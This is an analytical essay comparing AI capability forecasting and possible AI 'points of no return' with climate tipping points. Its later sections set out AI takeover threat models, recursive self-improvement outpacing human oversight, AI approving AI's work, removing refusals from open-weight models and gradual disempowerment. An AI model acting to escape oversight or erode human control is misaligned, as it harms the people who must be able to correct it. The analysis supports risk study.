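
Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey and now works at METR, revised a forecast after seven weeks. On 14 January 2026, her median estimate for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities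 (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative, and she raised it to more than 100 hours.

If the work week in METR's November update means about 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low, but her March forecast may prove too high. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks again, and she had doubted that anyone could measure horizons that long.

By contrast, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had earlier overestimated progress, thinking it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. After GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

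Most of the larger recent errors have been underestimates. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters expected these models to reach a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes.

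In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that figure by July.

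Forecasters have usually underestimated the speed of AI progress, but their errors vary too much between questions to be safely corrected by adding a fixed amount. Wider ranges would reflect this uncertainty better. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no possible result would have fallen within more than half of them. Readers could have given a range of 0 to 100, which was certain to include the answer.

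### Trends without a physical law

A climate model can use the wrong emissions and still be right about how the planet responds to them, because the response follows from physics. No known law similarly relates the computing power, data, money and ideas that companies put into an AI model to the length of the tasks it can complete, which METR measures in hours. The closest are the scaling laws, which relate a model's size and the computation used to train it to how well it predicts text. Researchers found these laws by fitting curves to experiments, and the laws don't specify which tasks a better model will be able to do.

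METR chose an exponential curve because it fits the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks almost the same as an exponential in its early part. METR has seen no sign of levelling off, and without one, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling, so the record so far can't show whether growth will continue for one more year or ten.

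Forecasters can still reason about causes. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, expected the faster growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers. They can't keep increasing it that fast once it takes a large share of their computing power. The argument is reasonable, but the slowdown hadn't appeared by METR's November update.

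AI may also speed up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revises forecasts of when AI systems will become so good at research that a company would rather keep them than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

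One estimate moved their forecasts by a year or more, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also reports that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### Measures that wear out

Temperature can be measured on the same scale today as in 1970, but AI benchmarks don't stay useful for that long. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some, but not all, of the questions right. If two models both score 0%, or both score 100%, one may still be much better than the other. Models now improve so quickly that they spend little time between these extremes on any one benchmark, which makes long trends hard to see.

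METR's time horizon had the same problem. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The most widely used measure of AI progress could not reliably measure the best models until METR released new tasks in November.

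New benchmarks cost more as models improve, because people have to write harder tasks and experts have to spend longer on them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that the $100,000 cost of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shocked many academics in 2024. METR would have to pay for 300 hours of skilled work to time three experts on a single 100-hour task, and it needs many such tasks.

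Task length may also stop being a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is almost impossible to split among several people, but a project that would take one person a year usually breaks into many shorter jobs. If AI agents can do each of those jobs and keep good records, they might complete the whole project without being much more capable than agents with a two-week time horizon. The measured time horizon could then rise sharply without a similar rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, since even well-organised projects need people who understand the whole.

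Even a benchmark that still works may not measure how much ability a model has. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A model that scores 80% isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40%, whereas two watts per square metre of radiative forcing is twice as much as one.

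METR's scale seems to have this problem too, even though it uses hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, may have come from models moving through this range. That can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the best models were already above 30 minutes by then.

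### From capability to harm

Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would not be enough for a government to predict harm. Suppose it knew that by next summer a model would be able to guide a beginner through every step of making a dangerous virus. To estimate the damage, it would also need to know how many people would try, how often the model's help would turn failure into success, how often security measures and public health services would then prevent harm, and how much damage each remaining success would do.

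The expected harm is roughly the product of these four quantities:

expected harm = attempts × added chance of success × chance that defences fail × damage per success

A capability forecast helps estimate only one of the four quantities, the added chance of success. If the estimates of the other three could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Some of the quantities also depend on each other. If a government announces that a model is dangerous, hospitals and laboratories may improve their defences, but more people may try to misuse the model.

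Climate scientists also find damage harder to project than warming, because damage depends on where people live and how well they prepare. But the hazard itself is physical, since warmer air can hold more water vapour and so produce heavier rain. Misuse of an AI model depends on people's intentions, and nobody can calculate from the model's design how many people will want to misuse it.

AI companies have trouble even judging from test results how dangerous a model is. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because of the information the models could give about biological and other weapons. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the companies could neither prove that the models posed such risks nor rule them out. Better benchmarks would help only partly, because a model that answers every question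 about a virus correctly may still be of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work.

The AI Digest survey covered risk by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and Epoch AI judged that this had happened. Giving 30% to one event that then happened isn't a serious error, since such events should happen three times in ten. The larger limitation is that the rating describes what a model could help someone do, so OpenAI could raise it without any attack having taken place.

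The survey also asked about the risk that AI would become dangerously persuasive. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts about it. Temperature forecasts are easier to check because many separate weather services record the temperature, whereas a company can stop rating a risk whenever it chooses.

Records of actual harm are a better guide, but they are sparse. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more. More data would help most with frequent harms, such as fraud. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a government would have to estimate each quantity separately, using laboratory trials, tests of its defences and reports of failed attempts.

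## When a climate tipping point is crossed and when its effects arrive

Climate scientists also have to estimate catastrophes that nobody has recorded, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. Some large parts of the climate, called tipping elements, don't always follow the steady relationship between forcing and warming that made the old temperature projections work. They can shift to a new state once warming passes a threshold.

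A shift past a climate tipping point has a commitment, the moment when it becomes unavoidable, and a realization, the period in which it happens. The two can be far apart. Within this century, people could make the melting of the Greenland ice sheet unavoidable, but most of the melting would still take place thousands of years from now.

### Thresholds and transition times

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the evidence and listed nine tipping elements that affect the whole Earth system and seven with mainly regional effects. To qualify, an element had to undergo change that sustains itself beyond a certain level of warming. Arctic summer sea ice didn't qualify. Its melting exposes darker ocean, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, but this feedback is too weak to keep the loss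 going if warming stops.

The table gives six of the elements, with the range of estimates in brackets.

| Tipping element | Warming threshold | Transition time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | About 10 |
| Sinking of surface water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 (5–50) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 (15–300) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6), probably lower with deforestation | 100 (50–200) |
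| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |

Corals and the Greenland ice sheet have the same threshold in this assessment, but the ice sheet takes about a thousand times as long to change. A government therefore cannot tell from the threshold alone when the damage will arrive.

Corals change quickly because heat kills them directly. In water that is too warm, they expel the algae that live in their tissue and feed them. The corals turn white, which is called bleaching, and many then die.

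The surface of the Greenland ice sheet is high up, where the air is cold. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Beyond some threshold, the melting continues even if the climate stops warming. Cooling the planet to just below the threshold would not bring a lost ice sheet back, because ice covers Greenland completely only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5°C.

Even once the Greenland ice sheet is committed to melting, emissions affect how fast it melts. The further warming goes past the threshold, the less time this takes, down to about 1,000 years. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the seas by about seven metres. If it melted over 10,000 years, the seas would rise by an average of 0.7 millimetres a year, less than a fifth of the present rise from all causes. Coastal cities would have a much harder time keeping up if it melted over 1,000 years, because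 the average would be 7 millimetres a year.

Greenland's threshold is also disputed. It is about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7°C in three models. In another, there was no single threshold for collapse, but some of the ice loss became irreversible at around 2 to 2.5°C. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* has since revised the 2022 estimate.

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north. There the water cools, becomes dense and sinks, which draws more salty water north. Warming makes the surface water lighter by heating it and adding fresh water from rain and melting ice. If less water sinks, less salt arrives, and the circulation can weaken further by itself. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that a collapse would cool parts of the North Atlantic region by 4 to 10°C while the rest of the world stayed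 warm.

The assessment describes crossing a tipping point as "possible" when warming is above the bottom of the estimated range for its threshold and "likely" when warming is above the best estimate. Human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025, which is about the bottom of the 1.4 to 8°C range for the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). The width of that range mostly reflects how little scientists know about where the threshold is, and the assessment gives the range low confidence.

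### Corals and the Atlantic circulation since 2025

The 2025 report puts the threshold for warm-water corals at 1.2°C, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C, lower than Armstrong McKay and colleagues' estimate. According to Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, which summarises the findings, reefs are more than 99% likely to tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C and never goes higher. Most of the world's reefs could therefore be lost even if countries meet the strictest goal of the Paris Agreement.

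The previous report, published in 2023, didn't say reefs had reached their tipping point, although warming had already passed 1.2°C. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) attribute the change to two developments between 2023 and 2025. The most severe bleaching event on record exposed more than 80% of reefs to enough heat to cause bleaching, and it became clear that warming would soon pass 1.5°C as well. Reefs exposed to this heat don't necessarily die, and some will last longer than others. "It's a process", they write, and they still think people can keep functioning reefs at a meaningful scale by bringing warming back below 1.2°C quickly.

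Scientists agree much less about the Atlantic. The *Case Studies* page says nobody can rule out that the AMOC has already passed a tipping point. In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss whether the circulation could collapse. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* that the experts broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, but disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic emissions could make it tip at all.

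Direct measurements of the AMOC go back only about 20 years, which is too short to separate the effect of warming from natural swings. Some researchers have looked instead for statistical early warnings. A system should recover more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues cited such signals as evidence that the AMOC was becoming less stable. The experts in 2026 concluded that these methods are not yet fit for use in the real world, partly because they can give false alarms. They also found that the evidence for complete collapses in the distant past is weaker than scientists once thought.

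The workshop report also criticises the usual way of testing for a collapse, in which modellers add large amounts of fresh water to a simulated North Atlantic. Greenland can't melt fast enough to supply that much water, and a warmer atmosphere may weaken the circulation differently, by reducing the heat the ocean gives off. Results from the fresh-water tests may therefore not apply to warming caused by CO2.

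The AMOC may not have a fixed threshold. *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (SciTechDaily, 2026), an article from Utrecht University, reports that whether the circulation survives could depend on how fast the Earth warms. If two worlds both reached 3°C of warming, one in 80 years and the other in 300, the circulation could then survive in only one of them.

### What happens when emissions stop

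Governments can still keep temperatures below thresholds that warming has not yet reached, because the surface would roughly stop warming once CO2 emissions stopped.

MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, used 18 climate models to test whether warming continues after CO2 emissions stop. In each model, emissions stopped once they totalled 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 billion tonnes of CO2. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by −0.07°C on average, with results from −0.36 to +0.29°C. The best estimate of the zero emissions commitment is therefore close to zero, although warming continues for centuries in some models. A rise of 0.29°C would take the world from its present temperature past 1.5°C.

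In 2007 the IPCC gave prominence to calculations of how much the planet would warm if the amount of greenhouse gas in the air stayed the same. That warming would come mainly from future emissions, because the ocean and plants keep absorbing CO2 and people can hold its concentration constant only by continuing to emit. Many readers thought past emissions had already made this warming inevitable. The common belief that past emissions have locked in decades of warming comes largely from this confusion between constant concentrations and zero emissions.

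Constant forcing would add about 0.7°C to today's warming, whereas zero CO2 emissions would add roughly nothing. Human forcing is 3.10 watts per square metre, and the planet has recently been gaining heat at about 1.04 watts per square metre. The other 2.06 watts is the extra heat that 1.37°C of warming sends back to space, or about 1.5 watts per degree. At that rate, the surface would have to warm by about 2.1°C in total to balance the full 3.10 watts. This is a rough calculation, and using the larger energy imbalance of the last few years would give a figure higher than 0.7°C.

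If people stopped burning fossil fuels overnight, cooling aerosols would disappear within weeks and the planet would warm for a while. Methane and other short-lived greenhouse gases would then decline and gradually offset this warming.

Temperature levels off once emissions reach zero, but Susan Solomon and colleagues calculated in 2009 that it would not fall significantly for at least a thousand years. Seas would also keep rising.

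If warming has already passed a threshold when emissions reach zero, it stays above that threshold unless people remove CO2 from the air. Bringing warming down from 1.37°C to the corals' threshold of 1.2°C would mean removing about 380 billion tonnes, or nearly nine years of present emissions, in addition to ending emissions. This assumes that removal cools the planet as much as emissions warm it, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes.

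### How long a threshold can be exceeded safely

Overshoot means going above a threshold for a time and then returning below it. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) showed that overshoot often does not commit the world to the outcome, because a slow system needs time to leave its old state. Scientists had long assumed that any overshoot would make the outcome inevitable.

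One study used a simple model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), with a threshold of 4°C of warming, to compare two paths that both ended at 1.5°C. On the first, warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to come down. The flow fell from 9 to 2 million cubic metres a second and never recovered. On the second, warming peaked at 6°C but came down in 1,150 years. The circulation weakened badly but then recovered, because the warming, though greater, didn't last as long.

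A slow system becomes committed to tipping some time after it crosses the threshold, when it has changed so much that even the fastest possible cooling can't bring it back.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, had worked out how long an overshoot can last. In the form used in the 2021 study, a system avoids tipping if:

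*t* < 4*τ* / √*χ*

Here *t* is the time spent above the threshold. *τ* is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at the temperature where warming settles. *χ* is the peak excess over the threshold, divided by the distance between the threshold and that final temperature. The safe time is inversely proportional to the square root of the excess.

For example, a hypothetical system might have a threshold of 2.5°C and a recovery time of 10 years, in a world where warming eventually settles at 1.5°C. The threshold is 1°C above the final temperature, so *χ* equals the excess in degrees. If warming peaks at 2.75°C, the excess is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the system can safely spend up to 80 years above the threshold. If warming peaks at 3.5°C, the excess is 1, four times as large, and the limit halves to 40 years.

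A higher peak also takes longer to reverse, so the rule leaves less room for overshoot than it appears to. Suppose people could cool the planet by 0.1°C a decade, which would mean removing about 22 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, half of what they now emit. Cooling from 2.75°C to the threshold would take 25 years, well within the 80-year limit, but cooling from 3.5°C would take 100 years, and the system would tip long before then.

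Ritchie and colleagues' 2021 study also compared slow and fast systems. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to settle at 1.5°C, the modelled ice cap melted but the Amazon forest survived, because warming never reached the forest's threshold. When it peaked at 5°C and settled within 120 years, the ice cap survived and the forest died. Fast systems therefore limit how high warming can safely peak, while slow ones limit how high it can safely stay.

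The rule applies only if the threshold is what mathematicians call a fold, where the system's present stable state disappears. The temperature also has to change slowly compared with the system and follow a smooth curve near its peak. Random disturbances have to be small, since a large one can tip a system even when average warming stays below the threshold. This is a serious problem for applying the rule to corals, which a single marine heatwave can kill. The rule also doesn't cover a system that tips because warming is too fast, as the AMOC might.

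The 2021 study treated each tipping element separately, although one can trigger another. Its models were also very simple, and their results shouldn't be read as safety limits. The results suggest that an ice cap with a threshold of 2°C could survive a peak of 3°C if warming returned to 1.5°C within 400 years. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think a safe overshoot for the real ice sheets would probably last only decades, though the exact length is uncertain.

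Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) quotes Peter Cox, who co-wrote the study, as saying "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Another scientist, Lade, worried that people would misread the study as permission to wait a century. The best answer to that reading is that nobody can yet remove CO2 on anything like the scale needed to cool the planet.

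### The dispute over the term

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that scientists should mostly stop grouping these changes under one name. Malcolm Gladwell popularized "tipping point" in a 2000 bestseller about social trends. James Hansen and other climate scientists then adopted the term, partly to make the danger feel urgent. Hansen once testified that the emissions from a single coal plant in Iowa could push ice sheets past a tipping point.

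Their first objection is that the term covers changes with little in common. Most people take it to mean something sudden, self-sustaining and irreversible. Ice-sheet loss is self-sustaining and irreversible but very slow. Researchers have also applied the term to clean energy prices and food waste, and anyone who uses it for AI also has to say which of these traits they mean. The word "point" is misleading too. In at least one climate model, the AMOC collapses in some runs and survives in others with the same emissions, so no single temperature separates the two outcomes.

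They also doubt that the term leads to action. Governments tend to change policy after events people can see, such as floods and fires, and a tipping point is hard to recognise even while it is happening. The term can also make people think that 1.5°C is a cliff. A study of climate negotiators in 2017 found that many confused the agreed temperature limits with physical tipping points. People who believe this may give up once the world has passed 1.5°C, or stop trusting scientists if nothing dramatic happens.

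Coverage of corals supports this last worry. Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) has a title that is far more final than the findings justify, although the text says the reefs will be lost "unless global warming is reversed". McField and colleagues had to explain that conservation was still worth paying for.

Kopp and colleagues have less evidence that the term "tipping point" causes fatalism, and they present this as a hypothesis to test. In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points felt about as able to control climate change as people who read about gradual warming. This suggests that the term does little to motivate or discourage people.

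The tipping-point research that Kopp and colleagues criticise partly answers their criticisms. Armstrong McKay and colleagues don't claim that tipping has to be abrupt. They deliberately include ice sheets, because ice loss that is locked in can make the seas rise faster in the near future even if it takes millennia to finish. They also give a range for every threshold, and their finding that the risk grows between 1.5 and 2°C agrees with Kopp and colleagues' view that every fraction of a degree matters. Grist, an environmental news site, reports that Kopp thinks the emphasis on tipping points might have made sense 20 years ago, when the effects of warming were less obvious.

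Kopp and colleagues are right that the single label "tipping point" hides too much, but scientists still need a way to say that an outcome can become unavoidable long before anyone sees it. Kopp and colleagues propose that scientists state separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, and call the least understood cases "potential surprises". That would be more useful to people who have to prepare. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how many centimetres the water could rise in the next hundred years, and can't get that from the date Greenland passed its threshold.

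## Whether AI has points of no return of the same kind

People who want to prevent a loss, and not only prepare for it, need to know the date after which their work can no longer change the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument about AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He thinks planners should care about the point of no return, when the people working on the risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". This comes before the day an AI system gains political control of the world, which most people would consider the date of the takeover. For support, he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who mentioned climate change as a case where the effects come long after the chance to prevent them.

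Kokotajlo gives three examples of a point of no return, and no AI is in charge in any of them. A company might have a superhuman AI locked away that nobody knows how to make safe, while rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to talk them out of it. Fairly weak AI systems might earn so much money across the economy that politicians refuse to slow their development. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, and people might use it to make politics so tribal that no government will listen to warnings. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, he adds that the point of no return could well come before the world economy visibly speeds up, though he doesn't think his arguments settle it.

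A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what people can do. A ball in free fall gains about 10 metres per second every second. If the only net available can stop the ball at speeds up to 20 metres per second, the point of no return comes after two seconds, and with a net that works up to 40 metres per second it comes after four. Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point relative to a particular group and the influence it has now.

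The objection applies to ice sheets too. Whether Greenland's ice is beyond saving depends on how fast people could cool the planet, and a cheap way to remove CO2 would postpone the point of no return. But climate scientists can express that ability to cool the planet as a number, in degrees per decade. The means of stopping an AI catastrophe include laws, treaties, technical research and switching off computers, and nobody can combine these into a single number.

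### Four candidates

Researchers have described several ways in which AI could permanently take a decision away from people. The table covers four of them, using the same questions that scientists can at least partly answer about an ice sheet.

| Candidate | Is there a threshold? | Can people measure it beforehand? | From commitment to realization | Can people undo an overshoot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
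| Greenland ice sheet, for comparison | About 1.5°C (0.8–3°C) | Warming, yes; the threshold, only as a range | 1,000 to 15,000 years | Yes, if they cool the planet soon enough |
| Release of a dangerous open-weight model | Yes, the release | The date, yes; the danger, only partly | Days to years | Not the release, but perhaps the harm |
| AI that speeds up AI research beyond human oversight | Yes, in economic models | Not reliably | Unknown | Probably, while people control the computers |
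| Gradual loss of human influence | None known | Only through indirect signs | Years to decades | Early on, yes; later, perhaps not |
| Stable rule enforced by AI | Yes, when nobody can overthrow it | Partly | Short, but the rule could last millions of years | Hardly at all |

The time ranges for AI are rough judgements, because none of these things has happened in full.

### Releasing an open-weight model

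An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can withdraw that access, but once it publishes the parameters it can't recall them, because copies sit on computers it doesn't control. Anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Makrehchi contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody releases them, with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and complex plants.

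Releasing a model has the clearest threshold of the four candidates, since it happens on a specific date and someone decides to do it. It is harder to establish whether the model is dangerous. A developer can test it before release, but users may later add tools or train it further in ways that bring out abilities the tests missed.

The claim that releasing a model is irreversible is strong for the model's availability but much weaker for the harm, because defences can still limit the harm. Faster updates would protect Firefox users from attacks like the ones Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, even though the model is still available. Defences against a new virus would take much longer to build, so a model that could help make one would stay dangerous for longer. Withholding a model may also achieve only a limited delay if another developer publishes a similar one.

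### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. If each generation greatly speeds up work on the next, people may not have time to check a model properly before it helps build its successor, and they could lose oversight even if no single system fails.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different versions of this. Two researchers at METR found in a July 2026 note that some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research done without people. It has been going on for years under the loosest definition but has not begun under the strictest.

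Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. Their main calculation multiplies three quantities:

*r* × *p* × *c* > 1

Here *r*, the return to research, is how fast training efficiency grows compared with the effort companies put in. Training is more efficient when it takes less computation to bring a model to a given level. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The effect of efficiency on capability, *c*, is about 6.5, which means tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining quantity, *p*, is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity.

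The product exceeds 1 only if *p* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that *p* has been around 9% since coding agents appeared and has risen lately. At 9%, the product is about 0.6. To sustain the acceleration, the 7 points from tripling efficiency would also have to triple research productivity, but at 9% a point they would not quite double it.

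The researchers call this calibration very rough, and small changes to it can reverse the answer. They use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency but also list a tenfold estimate. With the higher figure and nothing else changed, the product is about 1.2, and AI research would already have passed the threshold. The product falls again if companies' research effort has grown faster than threefold, which is also plausible, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

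Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and examines what would happen when AI research crossed it. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

In this formula, *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 10%, *χ* is 60% and *σ* is 5%, then *R* is 1.2, and a small improvement leads, one development cycle later, to another at most 1.2 times as large. At that rate, with six-month cycles, the effect would take almost two years to double, and it would take longer if *R* were only just above the threshold.

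AI research, like an ice sheet, could therefore cross the threshold before anyone saw an acceleration. Rapid progress alone also doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed, because in Burtsev's simplest model extra money and chips speed up progress without changing *R*.

Checking one company at a time might not reveal the crossing either, because companies learn from each other. If two companies each had an *R* of 0.7 from their own improvements and gained another 0.4 from the other's, each would be below 1 alone, but together they would reach 1.1.

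A melting ice sheet keeps melting once it has passed its threshold, whereas *R* can fall back below 1 without intervention. Easy discoveries run out, which raises *σ*. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part limits progress. For example, software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

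Crossing the threshold also does not mean that people have lost control. A company could stop a self-sustaining loop by cutting off the computers running it, provided it still controlled them and was willing to fall behind its rivals. It could also lose oversight of a loop far below the threshold by letting AI approve AI's work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the acceleration might stay within tasks such as coding and optimisation and have little effect on the wider economy.

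### What the 2026 evidence says about self-acceleration

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it surveyed 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

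Outside estimates are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic and argues that coding agents alone have plausibly made Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive.

A randomised experiment would be more convincing than a survey, but it has become difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that developers were choosing which tasks to submit partly to avoid doing certain tasks without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most, the experiment will probably understate AI's effect.

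Claude's results are strongest when a person has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, so a real training run would not become 52 times faster.

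In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

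Choosing what to try next remains harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. This result could easily make the models look too good, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

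These gains may not carry through to the whole research process. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. If review and direction took up a fifth of the work and AI made everything else instantaneous, the whole process would be only five times as fast. Computing power could be another limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading companies to estimate how far AI labour could make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but two versions of its model give divergent results.

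METR's October assessment, which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, comes closest to measuring the whole loop. It is good evidence that AI is meaningfully speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show where the threshold is, because that depends on how much the next improvement in AI will speed up research. To estimate that, METR would need comparable assessments across several generations of models and would have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of growth in staff and chips.

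Experts also disagree about what would count as a warning sign. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Governments could therefore see the sign they had been waiting for and still disagree about whether it was a warning. In the July note, two METR researchers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is reasonable given how uncertain the evidence is.

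### Losing influence a little at a time

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of that work, the need weakens, and so does people's ability to strike, refuse an order or take their skills elsewhere. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power, because each company replaces staff to keep up with its competitors and each ministry automates to save money.

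The losses can reinforce each other. A company that depends less on workers can spend more on influencing politicians, who may then weaken the laws that protect workers. AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment could shape what voters ask for. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly, though democracy has remained strong in some oil states, such as Norway.

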